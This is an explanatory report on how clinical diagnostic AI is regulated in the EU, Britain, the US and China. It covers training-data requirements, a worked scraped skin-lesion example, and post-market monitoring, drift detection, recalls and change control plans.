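Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. Three experts told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that they supported the plan.

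There are good arguments for it. A hospital can train and test a model on the kinds of patients it will be used on, which avoids some of the problems of using a model developed elsewhere. Its staff can compare the model's answers with later diagnoses and correct faults quickly. A full application for each model might also cost more than the hospital could recover, because it doesn't sell the models.

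However, the people judging the model would work for the hospital that built it, and they might be reluctant to stop a project that had taken years or brought the hospital prestige. The hospital may also have too few patients to test the model on rare diseases and small groups. If it sees 14 ill patients from one group each year, local testing won't reveal a moderate difference in sensitivity any sooner than a commercial study would.

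Academic status doesn't guarantee good data either. University researchers wrote many of the articles based on untraceable tables, and a hospital can download a scraped collection as easily as a company can. The boundary would also need careful drafting, because a teaching hospital might share its model with ten smaller hospitals in the same group, which may have different scanners and patients, and nobody on site able to test the model. Separate rules would protect those hospitals' patients only if the rules required each hospital to check the model before using it and to show the results to someone outside the group.

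## What European, British and international rules ask for

The European Union has binding legal requirements for training data, but they won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, developers selling diagnostic AI in Europe have to meet device regulations that hardly mention AI. Britain relies on even older device law, and regulators elsewhere rely mostly on guidelines and shared principles.

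### The European device regulations

The EU has two device regulations. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021 and covers products such as X-ray software. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) has applied since May 2022 and covers tests on samples from the body, including software that reads pathology slides. Some older products have later compliance deadlines, between 2027 and 2029.

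The MDR requires a clinical evaluation, and the IVDR requires a similar performance evaluation. For diagnostic software, a manufacturer does either evaluation in three steps. The maker of the pneumonia model would first show that white patches on an X-ray are associated with pneumonia, then that the software reliably finds such patches, and finally that its results are correct and useful in the intended patients.

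For most diagnostic software, a notified body checks this evidence. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that national authorities designate to assess products before sale. Under the MDR, software that informs diagnostic decisions is in class IIa, or in class IIb or III if a wrong decision could do serious harm.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board issued the official guidance on combining device law with the AI Act (MDCG, 2025). The guidance, which isn't legally binding, lists which products need a notified body. These are also the ones that count as high-risk under the AI Act.

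| Product containing AI | Notified body? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, not sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class B, C or D | Yes | Yes |
| Made and used within one hospital under the in-house rules | No | No |

A notified body doesn't necessarily review the technical documentation for every product. Before issuing a certificate, it has to assess the documentation of at least one device in each category for class IIa, and at least one in each narrower group for class IIb. If a company has five class IIa programs in one category, its certificate can cover a program whose training data the notified body has never examined. MDCG confirms that this sampling will continue under the AI Act.

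### What Article 10 of the AI Act adds

According to MDCG, the device regulations don't explicitly address risks specific to AI. The AI Act adds duties on human oversight, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity, and requires manufacturers to test against measures and thresholds they set in advance. Article 10 contains the Act's rules on data.

| Subject | What Article 10 requires | What the pneumonia model's developer would record |
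|---|---|---|
| Origin | Appropriate practices for collection and origin and, for personal data, the original purpose | Which hospitals took the X-rays, when, and that they did so for patient care |
| Preparation | Appropriate labelling, cleaning, updating and combining of data | Who made the diagnoses, and which images the developer removed |
| Assumptions | A statement of what the data are supposed to measure | Whether "pneumonia" means a white patch or a confirmed infection |
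| Availability | An assessment of whether enough suitable data exist | How many patients over 80 the developer needs and can obtain |
| Bias | A search for biases that could harm health or cause unlawful discrimination, and measures against them | Sensitivity by age, sex and ethnicity |
| Gaps | Identification of shortcomings that prevent compliance, and of ways to address them | Too few portable X-rays, and a plan to collect more |

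Article 10 also requires the data to be relevant to the intended purpose, "sufficiently" representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and gaps. The data must also suit the people on whom the software will be used and, where the purpose requires it, the setting. MDCG lists age, sex, gender, race, ethnicity, location and medical condition among the characteristics to consider.

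These standards cover training, validation and testing data. The AI Act uses "validation data" as engineers do, to mean data used to tune a model. A manufacturer's file may therefore contain a "validation set" that plays no part in the clinical validation required by device law.

### What "to the best extent possible" leaves open

The qualification applies to errors and completeness, not to relevance or representativeness, although "sufficiently" leaves some room there too. A developer can therefore argue that some wrong labels were unavoidable, but can't use the same words to excuse a dataset with almost no patients over 80.

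The Act sets no acceptable error rate, and Article 10 doesn't mention cost. Suppose a developer has 10,000 scraped skin photographs, 20% of them labelled with the wrong diagnosis. Having three dermatologists relabel them all would take about 500 hours and might reduce the error rate to 8%. Biopsy results could correct many of the remaining errors, but the developer can't get them because nobody knows who the patients were.

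The developer could claim to have done everything possible with those photographs. A notified body could reply that the developer could have used other photographs, from patients with biopsy results. Under the developer's reading, the law would require less of developers who knew less about their data. The notified body's reading fits the Article better, because developers also have to assess whether suitable data are available, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

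A technical standard could give a more practical answer. If a product meets a harmonised standard, one the EU has recognised in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The others, including the one on data and bias, were still in development.

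### Sensitive data and foundation models

The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 10's data standards unchanged but moved its rule on sensitive personal data into a new Article 4a. A developer may still use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, to find and correct bias only if this is strictly necessary and no other data would work. The developer must restrict access to the data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the permitted storage period ends, whichever comes first.

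Article 4a already applies, so developers can start checking for bias before the other requirements take effect. It also covers hospitals that use high-risk AI. But it doesn't give general permission to train on sensitive data. A developer who has scraped patients' photographs can't justify keeping them for training by saying they are also useful for measuring bias.

The amendments also rewrote the rule on suppliers. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk product must agree in writing with the manufacturer on the information and technical access the manufacturer needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Breaking the rule can lead to a fine. The voluntary master file proposed in the United States puts much less pressure on suppliers, though even under a European contract, a supplier can't hand over records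 it never kept.

A small network trained on ImageNet and released under an open licence would probably fall within the exemption. In that case, its supplier would have no obligations to the manufacturer under this rule, but the manufacturer would still have to comply with Article 10.

### When the requirements apply

The AI Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 postponed them by a year because standards and national supervision weren't ready.

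| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments take effect |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duplicate requirements can be limited |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 10 and the other high-risk requirements start to apply to AI in medical devices |
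| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

A manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A skin-lesion program launched in July 2028 could still be on sale in 2035 without ever complying with Article 10. The 2030 deadline may apply to programs meant for public hospitals, but the amendments don't specify whether these hospitals count as public authorities.

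This treatment could discourage improvements. A manufacturer that replaced scraped training images with documented ones might change the design enough to bring the whole product under the new requirements, while a competitor that kept its old model would avoid them.

### The argument over overlap and delay

The European Commission's December 2025 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* would revise both device regulations and move medical devices from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but hardly any apply directly to those in Section B, so product law has to supply equivalents. The law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* explains that the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopted detailed rules under device law. Until it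 adopted those rules, Article 10 would have no direct replacement.

The same question came up in the negotiations on the AI Act amendments. The European Parliament voted on 26 March 2026 to move devices to Section B, according to Medical Device Network. The member states' governments, in the Council, wanted to keep them in Section A, and on 7 May the two sides agreed to do so. Devices are in Section A under current law, but a separate bill to revise the device regulations could still move them.

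The Parliament's health committee has approved its version of that bill, which keeps most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the Parliament would vote in December. The Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text. A developer planning a product for 2029 therefore has to prepare for Article 10 without knowing whether it will apply directly.

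MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, regrets that the May agreement kept parallel requirements and now sees the device bill as the main way to remove them. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, it argues that manufacturers need legal certainty, notified bodies need clear criteria and patients need tools that are assessed throughout the product's life. A single set of rules could provide all three if it kept the substance of the AI Act.

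Critics of the Section B plan doubt that it would. The German Medical Association (2026) warned in July of legal uncertainty and reduced patient safety. It wants legislators either to drop the move or to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements and duties for users into the MDR. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, some of which are notified bodies, said after the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, so they aren't neutral, but manufacturers also have money at stake.

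In March, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, broadly welcomed several of the revision's proposed improvements, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*.

The AI Act and the device regulations partly duplicate each other. Both require risk management and quality management, and a manufacturer may combine the work for both and submit a single set of technical documents. The 2026 amendments also let the Commission limit an AI Act requirement where device law protects people at least as well. Limiting the requirements on the origin of training data would be hard to justify, because the device regulations have no comparable rule.

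The legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the postponement on other grounds in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Raposo thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly bought time. The extra year means patients will encounter more products whose training data nobody had to document, but applying the rules before there were standards and enough qualified notified bodies could have kept useful products from them. The delay is easier to defend than the indefinite exemption for products already on sale.

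### British rules and the AI Airlock

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on directives that the EU has since replaced. The regulations require evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended, but contain nothing like Article 10. Much stand-alone software falls into class I, where the manufacturer declares that its product complies and no outside body checks the evidence. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes. New duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in June 2025, ahead of any comparable reform of pre-sale checks.

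Britain also accepts many devices that have the EU's CE mark, and the MHRA has proposed to continue this indefinitely. EU rules on training data could therefore affect the software British patients encounter, even though the AI Act doesn't apply in Britain. Northern Ireland follows EU device law more directly. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes the proposed revision of that law.

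In 2024 the MHRA set up the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies, regulators and health service staff work together on problems of evidence before a product goes on sale. It chose five technologies for the pilot, including one that drafts summaries of radiology findings, one that answers doctors' questions using clinical guidelines, and one that monitors AI already in use in hospitals. A second group of seven followed in 2025.

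The pilot mainly produced lessons about testing, such as how to look for invented statements in generated text and how much explanation a clinician needs. It helps the MHRA write better guidance, but taking part doesn't authorise a product, and five voluntary participants are too few to show how common a fault is. The pilot also dealt more with how software behaves than with where its training data came from.

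In September 2025 the MHRA launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which has the broader task of recommending a new framework. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist who helped lead the STANDING Together project on data diversity, and its deputy chair is Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner. The commission collected evidence from the public over the following winter and was due to make its recommendations in 2026. These don't bind anyone until the government or the MHRA acts on them.

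### International principles and China's instructions

In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published ten principles of good machine learning practice. They build on a 2021 list from the American, Canadian and British regulators.

1. Understand the intended use, and involve experts from several fields throughout the product's life.
2. Follow good practice in software engineering, usability and security.
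3. Evaluate the device on data that represent the intended patients.
4. Keep training data independent of test data.
5. Choose a reference standard that is fit for its purpose.
6. Suit the model to the available data and the intended use.
7. Assess how people and the AI perform together.
8. Test under clinically relevant conditions.
9. Give users clear, essential information.
10. Monitor the model in use, and manage the risks of retraining.

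The principles are a useful checklist, and a manufacturer that follows them will have much of the evidence regulators ask for. But they are not binding and specify no numbers, so two manufacturers could both claim to follow the third principle even if one had data on 14 ill patients from a minority group and the other had data on 139.

China's device regulator is more specific in its 2022 guideline on registering AI devices, which is formally advisory. It tells manufacturers to collect data lawfully and, as far as possible, from several different types of hospital in different regions, using various makes of equipment. The guideline also covers the training and qualifications of the people who label the data, and how they settle disagreements.

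Under the guideline, training data should in principle be balanced between categories, while test data should reflect how often each category occurs in practice. Manufacturers have to search for duplicates to confirm that the two sets don't overlap. They may artificially enlarge the training set, but should in principle not do so with the test set, except for tests designed to provoke errors. If they use generated images, they have to describe and justify the method and state how many times larger the data set has become.

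Suppose a developer has 200 photographs of melanoma and 1,800 of harmless moles. The developer could generate another 1,600 melanoma images to balance the training set, but would have to report that the melanoma group is now nine times as large. If 5% of the lesions in the clinics are melanomas, a test set of 2,000 images should contain about 100 melanomas, all photographed from real patients. Following these instructions would have prevented some of the misleading scores described earlier, but the developer would still have to correct the inflated risk estimates that balanced training data can cause.

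### A skin-lesion classifier trained on scraped images

Suppose a company has trained a classifier on 12,000 photographs of skin lesions from online atlases, clinic websites and social media. The diagnoses come from the captions. Nobody recorded the patients' skin tone or knows whether they consented. The software is meant to help family doctors decide which patients need to see a dermatologist urgently.

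The company then tests the classifier on hospital patients with biopsy results, including 200 with skin cancer. The classifier finds 184 of the cancers, a sensitivity of 92%. Only six of those 200 patients have brown or black skin, and it finds all six of their cancers.

| System | Where the classifier would probably fail | Where the text leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| EU device regulation | Clinical evidence for darker skin | No explicit rule on the origin of training images |
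| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Origin of the data and representativeness | Label errors, a narrower intended purpose, and products first sold earlier |
| Great Britain | Clinical evidence for darker skin, if anyone outside the company checks it | No specific rule on training data |
| IMDRF principles | Representative data and a suitable reference standard | Nobody enforces them |
| China | Lawful collection from varied hospitals, and control of labelling | The guideline is advisory |

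A missed melanoma can be fatal, so the company should expect its product to fall into class IIb or III under the MDR and to need a notified body. The result for darker skin would be the weakest part of its evidence. A model that misses 39% of cancers in a group would still find six out of six about 5% of the time (0.61^6), so the test can't rule out a miss rate that high. The scraped training images are a less certain obstacle. A notified body could ask about them, and the MDCG considers that training data must represent the intended patients, but a company with strong clinical results could argue that the regulation itself doesn't forbid scraped images.

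That argument would be much weaker under the AI Act. The company can record where it downloaded each photograph, but usually not who took it or why. Article 10 doesn't expressly ban data of unknown origin, so the company might list the missing information as a gap. It would still have to explain how it had addressed the gap, and it couldn't show that the photographs sufficiently represent people with darker skin. Guessing skin tone from the pictures would be too unreliable to fill the gap.

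The company could try limiting the intended purpose to patients with light skin, because the Act's data requirements depend on that purpose. It would then have to define "light" in a way a family doctor could apply, and the notified body could ask whether the exclusion amounted to unlawful discrimination. Or the company could launch before 2 August 2028 and leave the design unchanged, and Article 10 might then never apply.

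Consent falls mainly under data protection law. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the company to consider why personal data was originally collected, but doesn't itself require consent. A photograph of a face usually identifies the patient, though a close-up of a mole may not, and the patient's diagnosis is sensitive health information. MDCG expects companies to comply fully with the EU's data protection rules, which apply today, whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable. Britain has similar rules.

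In Great Britain, the classifier's risk class would decide whether anyone outside the company examined its evidence before sale. The health service can set stricter requirements than device law. NICE, for example, required an extra check of DERM's results for people with black or brown skin. A hospital would have little reason to be less cautious with the new classifier.

The company could fix much of its test evidence by recruiting patients with darker skin in countries where they are more common, and recording skin tone when it takes the photographs. It would need 139 cancers in that group, instead of six, to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points. Recruiting new patients wouldn't fix the missing consent for existing photographs. Unless the company can trace those patients or find another lawful basis for using identifiable photographs, it has to remove the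 photographs and retrain the classifier.

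## Monitoring and updating the system after release

Diagnostic software can become less accurate after release even if nobody changes it, because the patients, equipment and users change. Post-market monitoring means collecting evidence about a device's performance once it is on sale, and acting on that evidence. If a developer trained the model on scraped or synthetic images, monitoring is also the last chance to find a fault that testing missed.

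### Why performance changes

Performance drift is a change in a model's accuracy over time. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two causes. In covariate shift, the patients or images change, but the signs of disease mean what they did before. This could happen if a hospital bought new X-ray machines or began to treat more people over 80. In concept drift, the relationship between the signs and the disease changes. For example, a new virus might cause white patches in parts of the lung where the model has learned to ignore them.

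The share of alarms that are correct also changes with the season. If 4% of X-rayed patients have pneumonia in winter and 1% in summer, that share falls from 27% to 8% for a model whose sensitivity and specificity both stay at 90%.

Clinicians' responses to the software also change. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites studies in which staff accepted fewer alerts as the alerts were repeated. Trusting the software too much is also dangerous. The paper describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations didn't significantly reduce that loss.

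Flaws in the training data may become apparent only when hospital routines change. For example, a model that identifies pneumonia only by recognising X-rays taken in bed will lose half its sensitivity if the hospital halves the share of pneumonia patients it X-rays in bed.

Few studies have measured drift in systems in use. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, analysed 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million American veterans. The algorithm's positive predictive value fell over time, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that false positives increased. The algorithm estimates general health risks and doesn't diagnose a disease, so the size of the change can't be applied to X-ray software. A falling predictive value also doesn't prove that a model has got worse, as the winter and summer figures show.

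### A monitoring plan

The hospital and the manufacturer should agree on the plan before the software goes live, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose giving every risk an indicator, a responsible person, a trigger and a response. Such a plan for the pneumonia model might look like this.

| What to watch | Who watches | Example of a trigger | First response |
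|---|---|---|---|
| Images going in | Imaging IT staff | A new scanner, or twice the usual share of rejected images | Test the software on that scanner's images |
| Results coming out | Radiology manager | Weekly alarms outside the expected range | Compare scanners, wards and software versions |
| What doctors do | Lead radiologist | Doctors dismiss nearly all alarms, or hardly any | Have doctors reread a sample without the software |
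| Confirmed diagnoses | Quality team | Sensitivity below the agreed limit, overall or in one group | Restrict or suspend use |
| Harm | Safety officer | Any serious incident | Save the image and result, and report it |

The scheme is untested, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin set no universal limits, because an acceptable error rate depends on the disease, the staffing and what would happen without the software. The limits must also allow for chance. If a team monitors 12 independent measures and investigates whenever one crosses a 5% significance threshold, it has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of at least one false alarm at each review.

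When a trigger goes off, the team should start with the explanations that are easiest to check. The scanner may be sending images in a new format, or the manufacturer may have installed an update. According to a 2026 study cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates, so the hospital needs to record the version with every result. If the images and the version are unchanged, the team can check whether the patients or the season explain the trigger, then whether the diagnoses are right, and finally the model itself.

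If the model is at fault, the hospital can stop using it on the affected scanner or patients, return to the previous version or switch it off. Someone must have the authority to do this. Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, an American non-profit for health-care safety, raised this issue at a conference in November. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) points out that someone must be responsible for each of three decisions: overriding one result, suspending the software across a unit, and bringing it back. Staff also need to know how to work without the software. If it sorts the radiologists' queue, for example, they need another way to find the urgent cases.

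### What is visible without confirmed diagnoses

A model's inputs and outputs are available immediately, but a confirmed diagnosis may take weeks, so a hospital can monitor the number of alarms in the meantime. Suppose it takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, or about 1,923 a week, and 2% of the patients have pneumonia. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the model should raise about 223 alarms a week. If the count varied only by chance, it would fall between 181 and 265 in nearly every week. Actual counts vary more than this, so the hospital should base its expected range on a silent trial.

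| Change in the model | Expected alarms per week | Would the hospital notice? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 223 | |
| Specificity falls from 90% to 85% | 317 | Yes, in the first week |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 219 | No |

Counting alarms quickly reveals a surge in false positives but gives almost no information about missed disease, because so few of the X-rays come from ill patients. The hospital can also run a fixed set of old X-rays through the software after each update to see whether the scores change. Even if they don't, the software may not suit today's patients.

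Comparing the software's answers with radiologists' reports gives a faster warning than waiting for diagnoses. But radiologists may have seen the software's answer or started from an AI draft, so a small random sample of X-rays read without the software makes a better comparison.

### How many confirmed cases it takes

To find out whether sensitivity has fallen, the hospital needs patients who certainly had the disease. If *p₀* is the expected sensitivity and *p₁* the lower value it wants to detect, it needs about this many:

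n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Detecting a fall from the expected 90% to 80% requires (1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)² ÷ 0.01, or about 86 cases. At 90%, the software would find about 77 of them, and the hospital would investigate if the software found 71 or fewer.

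A hospital that confirms six cases a month, perhaps because few patients have a CT scan, needs more than 14 months of data before anyone can be reasonably sure that sensitivity has fallen. If sensitivity is 80% throughout that time, the software will miss about nine more of these patients than expected, and there is still a one in five chance that the statistical test won't detect the fall.

By pooling their results, ten such hospitals would have 86 cases in about six weeks. But pooling can hide a fault that affects only one of them. If sensitivity falls to 80% at one hospital and stays at 90% at the other nine, the average falls to 89%. Detecting that one-point drop takes about 7,250 cases, or ten years at 60 a month. The hospitals should therefore also group their results by scanner, software version and type of patient, since a fault in one make of scanner will probably affect every hospital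 that uses it.

Which patients are checked matters as much as how many. If doctors order a CT scan only when the software flags a patient, every confirmed case will be one it flagged, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Someone also has to look for disease among the patients it cleared. In the hospital with 100,000 X-rays, that means about 88,400 patients a year, of whom 200 have pneumonia. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about two of the pneumonia cases, so it is more efficient to search the records for cleared patients who came back within days and turned out to be ill.

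### What recalls reveal

Public recall records give some idea of how authorised devices fare in use. In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's removal or correction of a product that breaks the rules the FDA enforces, so a software fix can count as a recall and the product may stay on sale.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list of AI devices with the agency's recall database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did much the same with a slightly earlier list.

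| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| AI devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of 182 recall events came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |

Lee and colleagues write that the share of recalls in the first year was about double that for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 events. At the end of the study, 108 events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the numbers. The total depends on the counting method, because one fault can produce several recall numbers and each counts as an event.

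Both studies link recalls to missing clinical evidence. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The link was much less certain after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. Devices with no information in their public documents about whether a study had been done had 1.39 times the recall rate, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Neither study proves that more testing would have prevented the recalls.

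Many recalls may also have little to do with AI, because an AI scanner recalled for a faulty power supply counts as a recalled AI device. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of stand-alone programs (Ren et al.).

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the causes manufacturers gave for 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 42%, compared with 7% of recalls of other 510(k) devices, and manufacturers were still investigating another 23%. None of the study's 42 categories of cause is specific to training data. A recall caused by wrong labels or unrepresentative patient data would probably be listed under "software design", so these records can't be used to determine how often bad data cause recalls.

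### What adverse-event reports miss

The FDA's adverse event database, MAUDE, contains reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. These two aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often people use each product, and a conscientious manufacturer may report more incidents.

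The reports are also incomplete. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, and 32% lack a date, compared with 22% for devices in general. The location matters because a model may fail in one hospital and work in another. In both reports classified as deaths, the patient's relatives didn't attribute the death to the device. In another case, a patient whose heart scan analysis was negative later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company found that its analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

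Drift rarely shows up in a single case. Suppose a model gives 100 patients an 80% risk of a disease and only 30 of them have it. The model is badly calibrated, but no single result is clearly a malfunction, since an 80% risk leaves a 20% chance of not having the disease. Babic and colleagues also describe a hypothetical program so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. They would have no particular reason to report it, so the regulator would never hear about it.

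Ren and colleagues' results suggest how much these channels miss. They searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries and found nothing about 826 of the 903 devices. Manufacturers had nevertheless recalled 22 of those 826, about half of all the recalled devices. The search may have missed reports filed under different names, but a hospital that finds no reports about a product shouldn't take that as evidence of safety.

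### Duties after release

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Urgent deadline | 5 working days | 10 days for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat | The same as the EU |
| Regular safety report | Not for most 510(k) devices | Yearly for classes IIb and III, every two years for IIa | The same as the EU |

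In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that reporting is optional for individual doctors and patients. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. A slow fall in sensitivity fits none of these categories well until someone can connect it with an injured patient. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also report every three months on changes in their training data and in the conditions in which hospitals use the device.

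On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which data to collect, what should trigger a reassessment and how to protect privacy. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the request set no new expectations. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, and no binding rule has followed.

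European device law goes further by requiring manufacturers to gather data actively under a written plan and to report a significant increase even in minor incidents. That reporting duty is the closest any of these rules come to detecting drift. But *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds a lack of guidance on AI-specific failures such as performance drift, so manufacturers largely decide for themselves what to measure.

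The AI Act also requires a monitoring plan, which a manufacturer can combine with the one required by device law. Hospitals will have to monitor high-risk systems according to the instructions, keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and stop using a system and tell the supplier if they think it presents a risk. For medical devices, these requirements matter mainly from August 2028. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, use prostate cancer software as an example to work out how the two laws' overlapping duties fall on manufacturers and hospitals.

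Many of the people who will have to carry out this monitoring are unfamiliar with the rules. A European Society of Radiology consensus, *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, cites a survey in which only 29% of AI device users considered themselves familiar with device law and post-market surveillance.

Britain's new post-market surveillance regulations took effect on 16 June 2025 and largely follow the EU's. They cover new devices and those already on sale that the manufacturer still supplies. The least demanding reporting requirement, a simpler report, applies to class I products, which include much stand-alone software and which no outside body checks before release.

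### Updating under a predetermined change control plan

Monitoring often shows that the model needs retraining. A significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new application to FDA, which can take months. A predetermined change control plan avoids this because FDA reviews the planned change in advance. FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*, and the current version dates from August 2025.

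FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lists three parts of the plan: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. A manufacturer can include a plan in a 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval application. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan needs a new application for the change.

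For the pneumonia model, the process could run as follows.

1. The developer describes the change. Once a year, it will retrain the same network on new X-rays from ten named hospitals. The intended use stays the same.
2. It sets out how it will collect the data. Each X-ray needs a documented origin, and a radiologist must label it without seeing the software's answer. The developer assigns new patients to training or testing before anyone looks at the results.
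3. It fixes the test. The new version must be at least as sensitive overall as the old one on the same test patients, and must not lose more than five percentage points in any listed group.
4. It assesses the impact. A better result for portable X-rays might come at the cost of more false alarms elsewhere, so the plan has to state how the developer will look for this and what it will do.
5. FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
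6. The developer retrains the model and runs the test. If the new version passes, the developer records the results, tells hospitals what has changed, releases the update and monitors it. If it fails, the old version stays in use.

Suppose the test includes 400 patients with pneumonia, 80 of whom are over 80 years old. The old version finds 360 of them and the new one finds 372, so overall sensitivity rises from 90% to 93%. But among the patients over 80, the new version finds only 64, compared with 72 for the old one, so sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. Under the plan, the developer can't release the new version. Without a limit fixed in advance, someone might well have argued that the overall gain justified the loss among the oldest patients.

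Retraining can bring back any data problem that the developer solved the first time, such as labels taken from AI-assisted reports. Each round also needs some new test patients, because reusing the same ones every year would gradually inflate the score. The plan covers only the changes it describes, so if the ten hospitals supply too few cases, the developer can't make up the number with images scraped from the web.

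A plan is unsuitable for changes that nobody can describe in advance. If a new lung disease appeared, the developer could retrain the model not to confuse it with pneumonia only if the plan allowed for that kind of change. Detecting the new disease would be a new intended use and need its own application.

### FDA's contract with ECRI

No American agency currently tracks how accurately AI devices perform across hospitals. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that it had won an FDA contract to monitor these devices in real use. Its head had mentioned the contract in November, without giving its value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals.

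Most of the published detail comes from a secondary source. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that a group of hospitals will advise on the work, and that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use and publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months begin after that, complete results can't appear before the spring of 2028.

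Yesil calls the project a nationwide system that monitors performance in real time. Health Data Management, which reported Schabacker's remarks, describes a more modest attempt to develop a way of evaluating devices with hospitals' help. The second description fits the recruitment timetable better. The programme doesn't give ECRI the power to take a product off the market.

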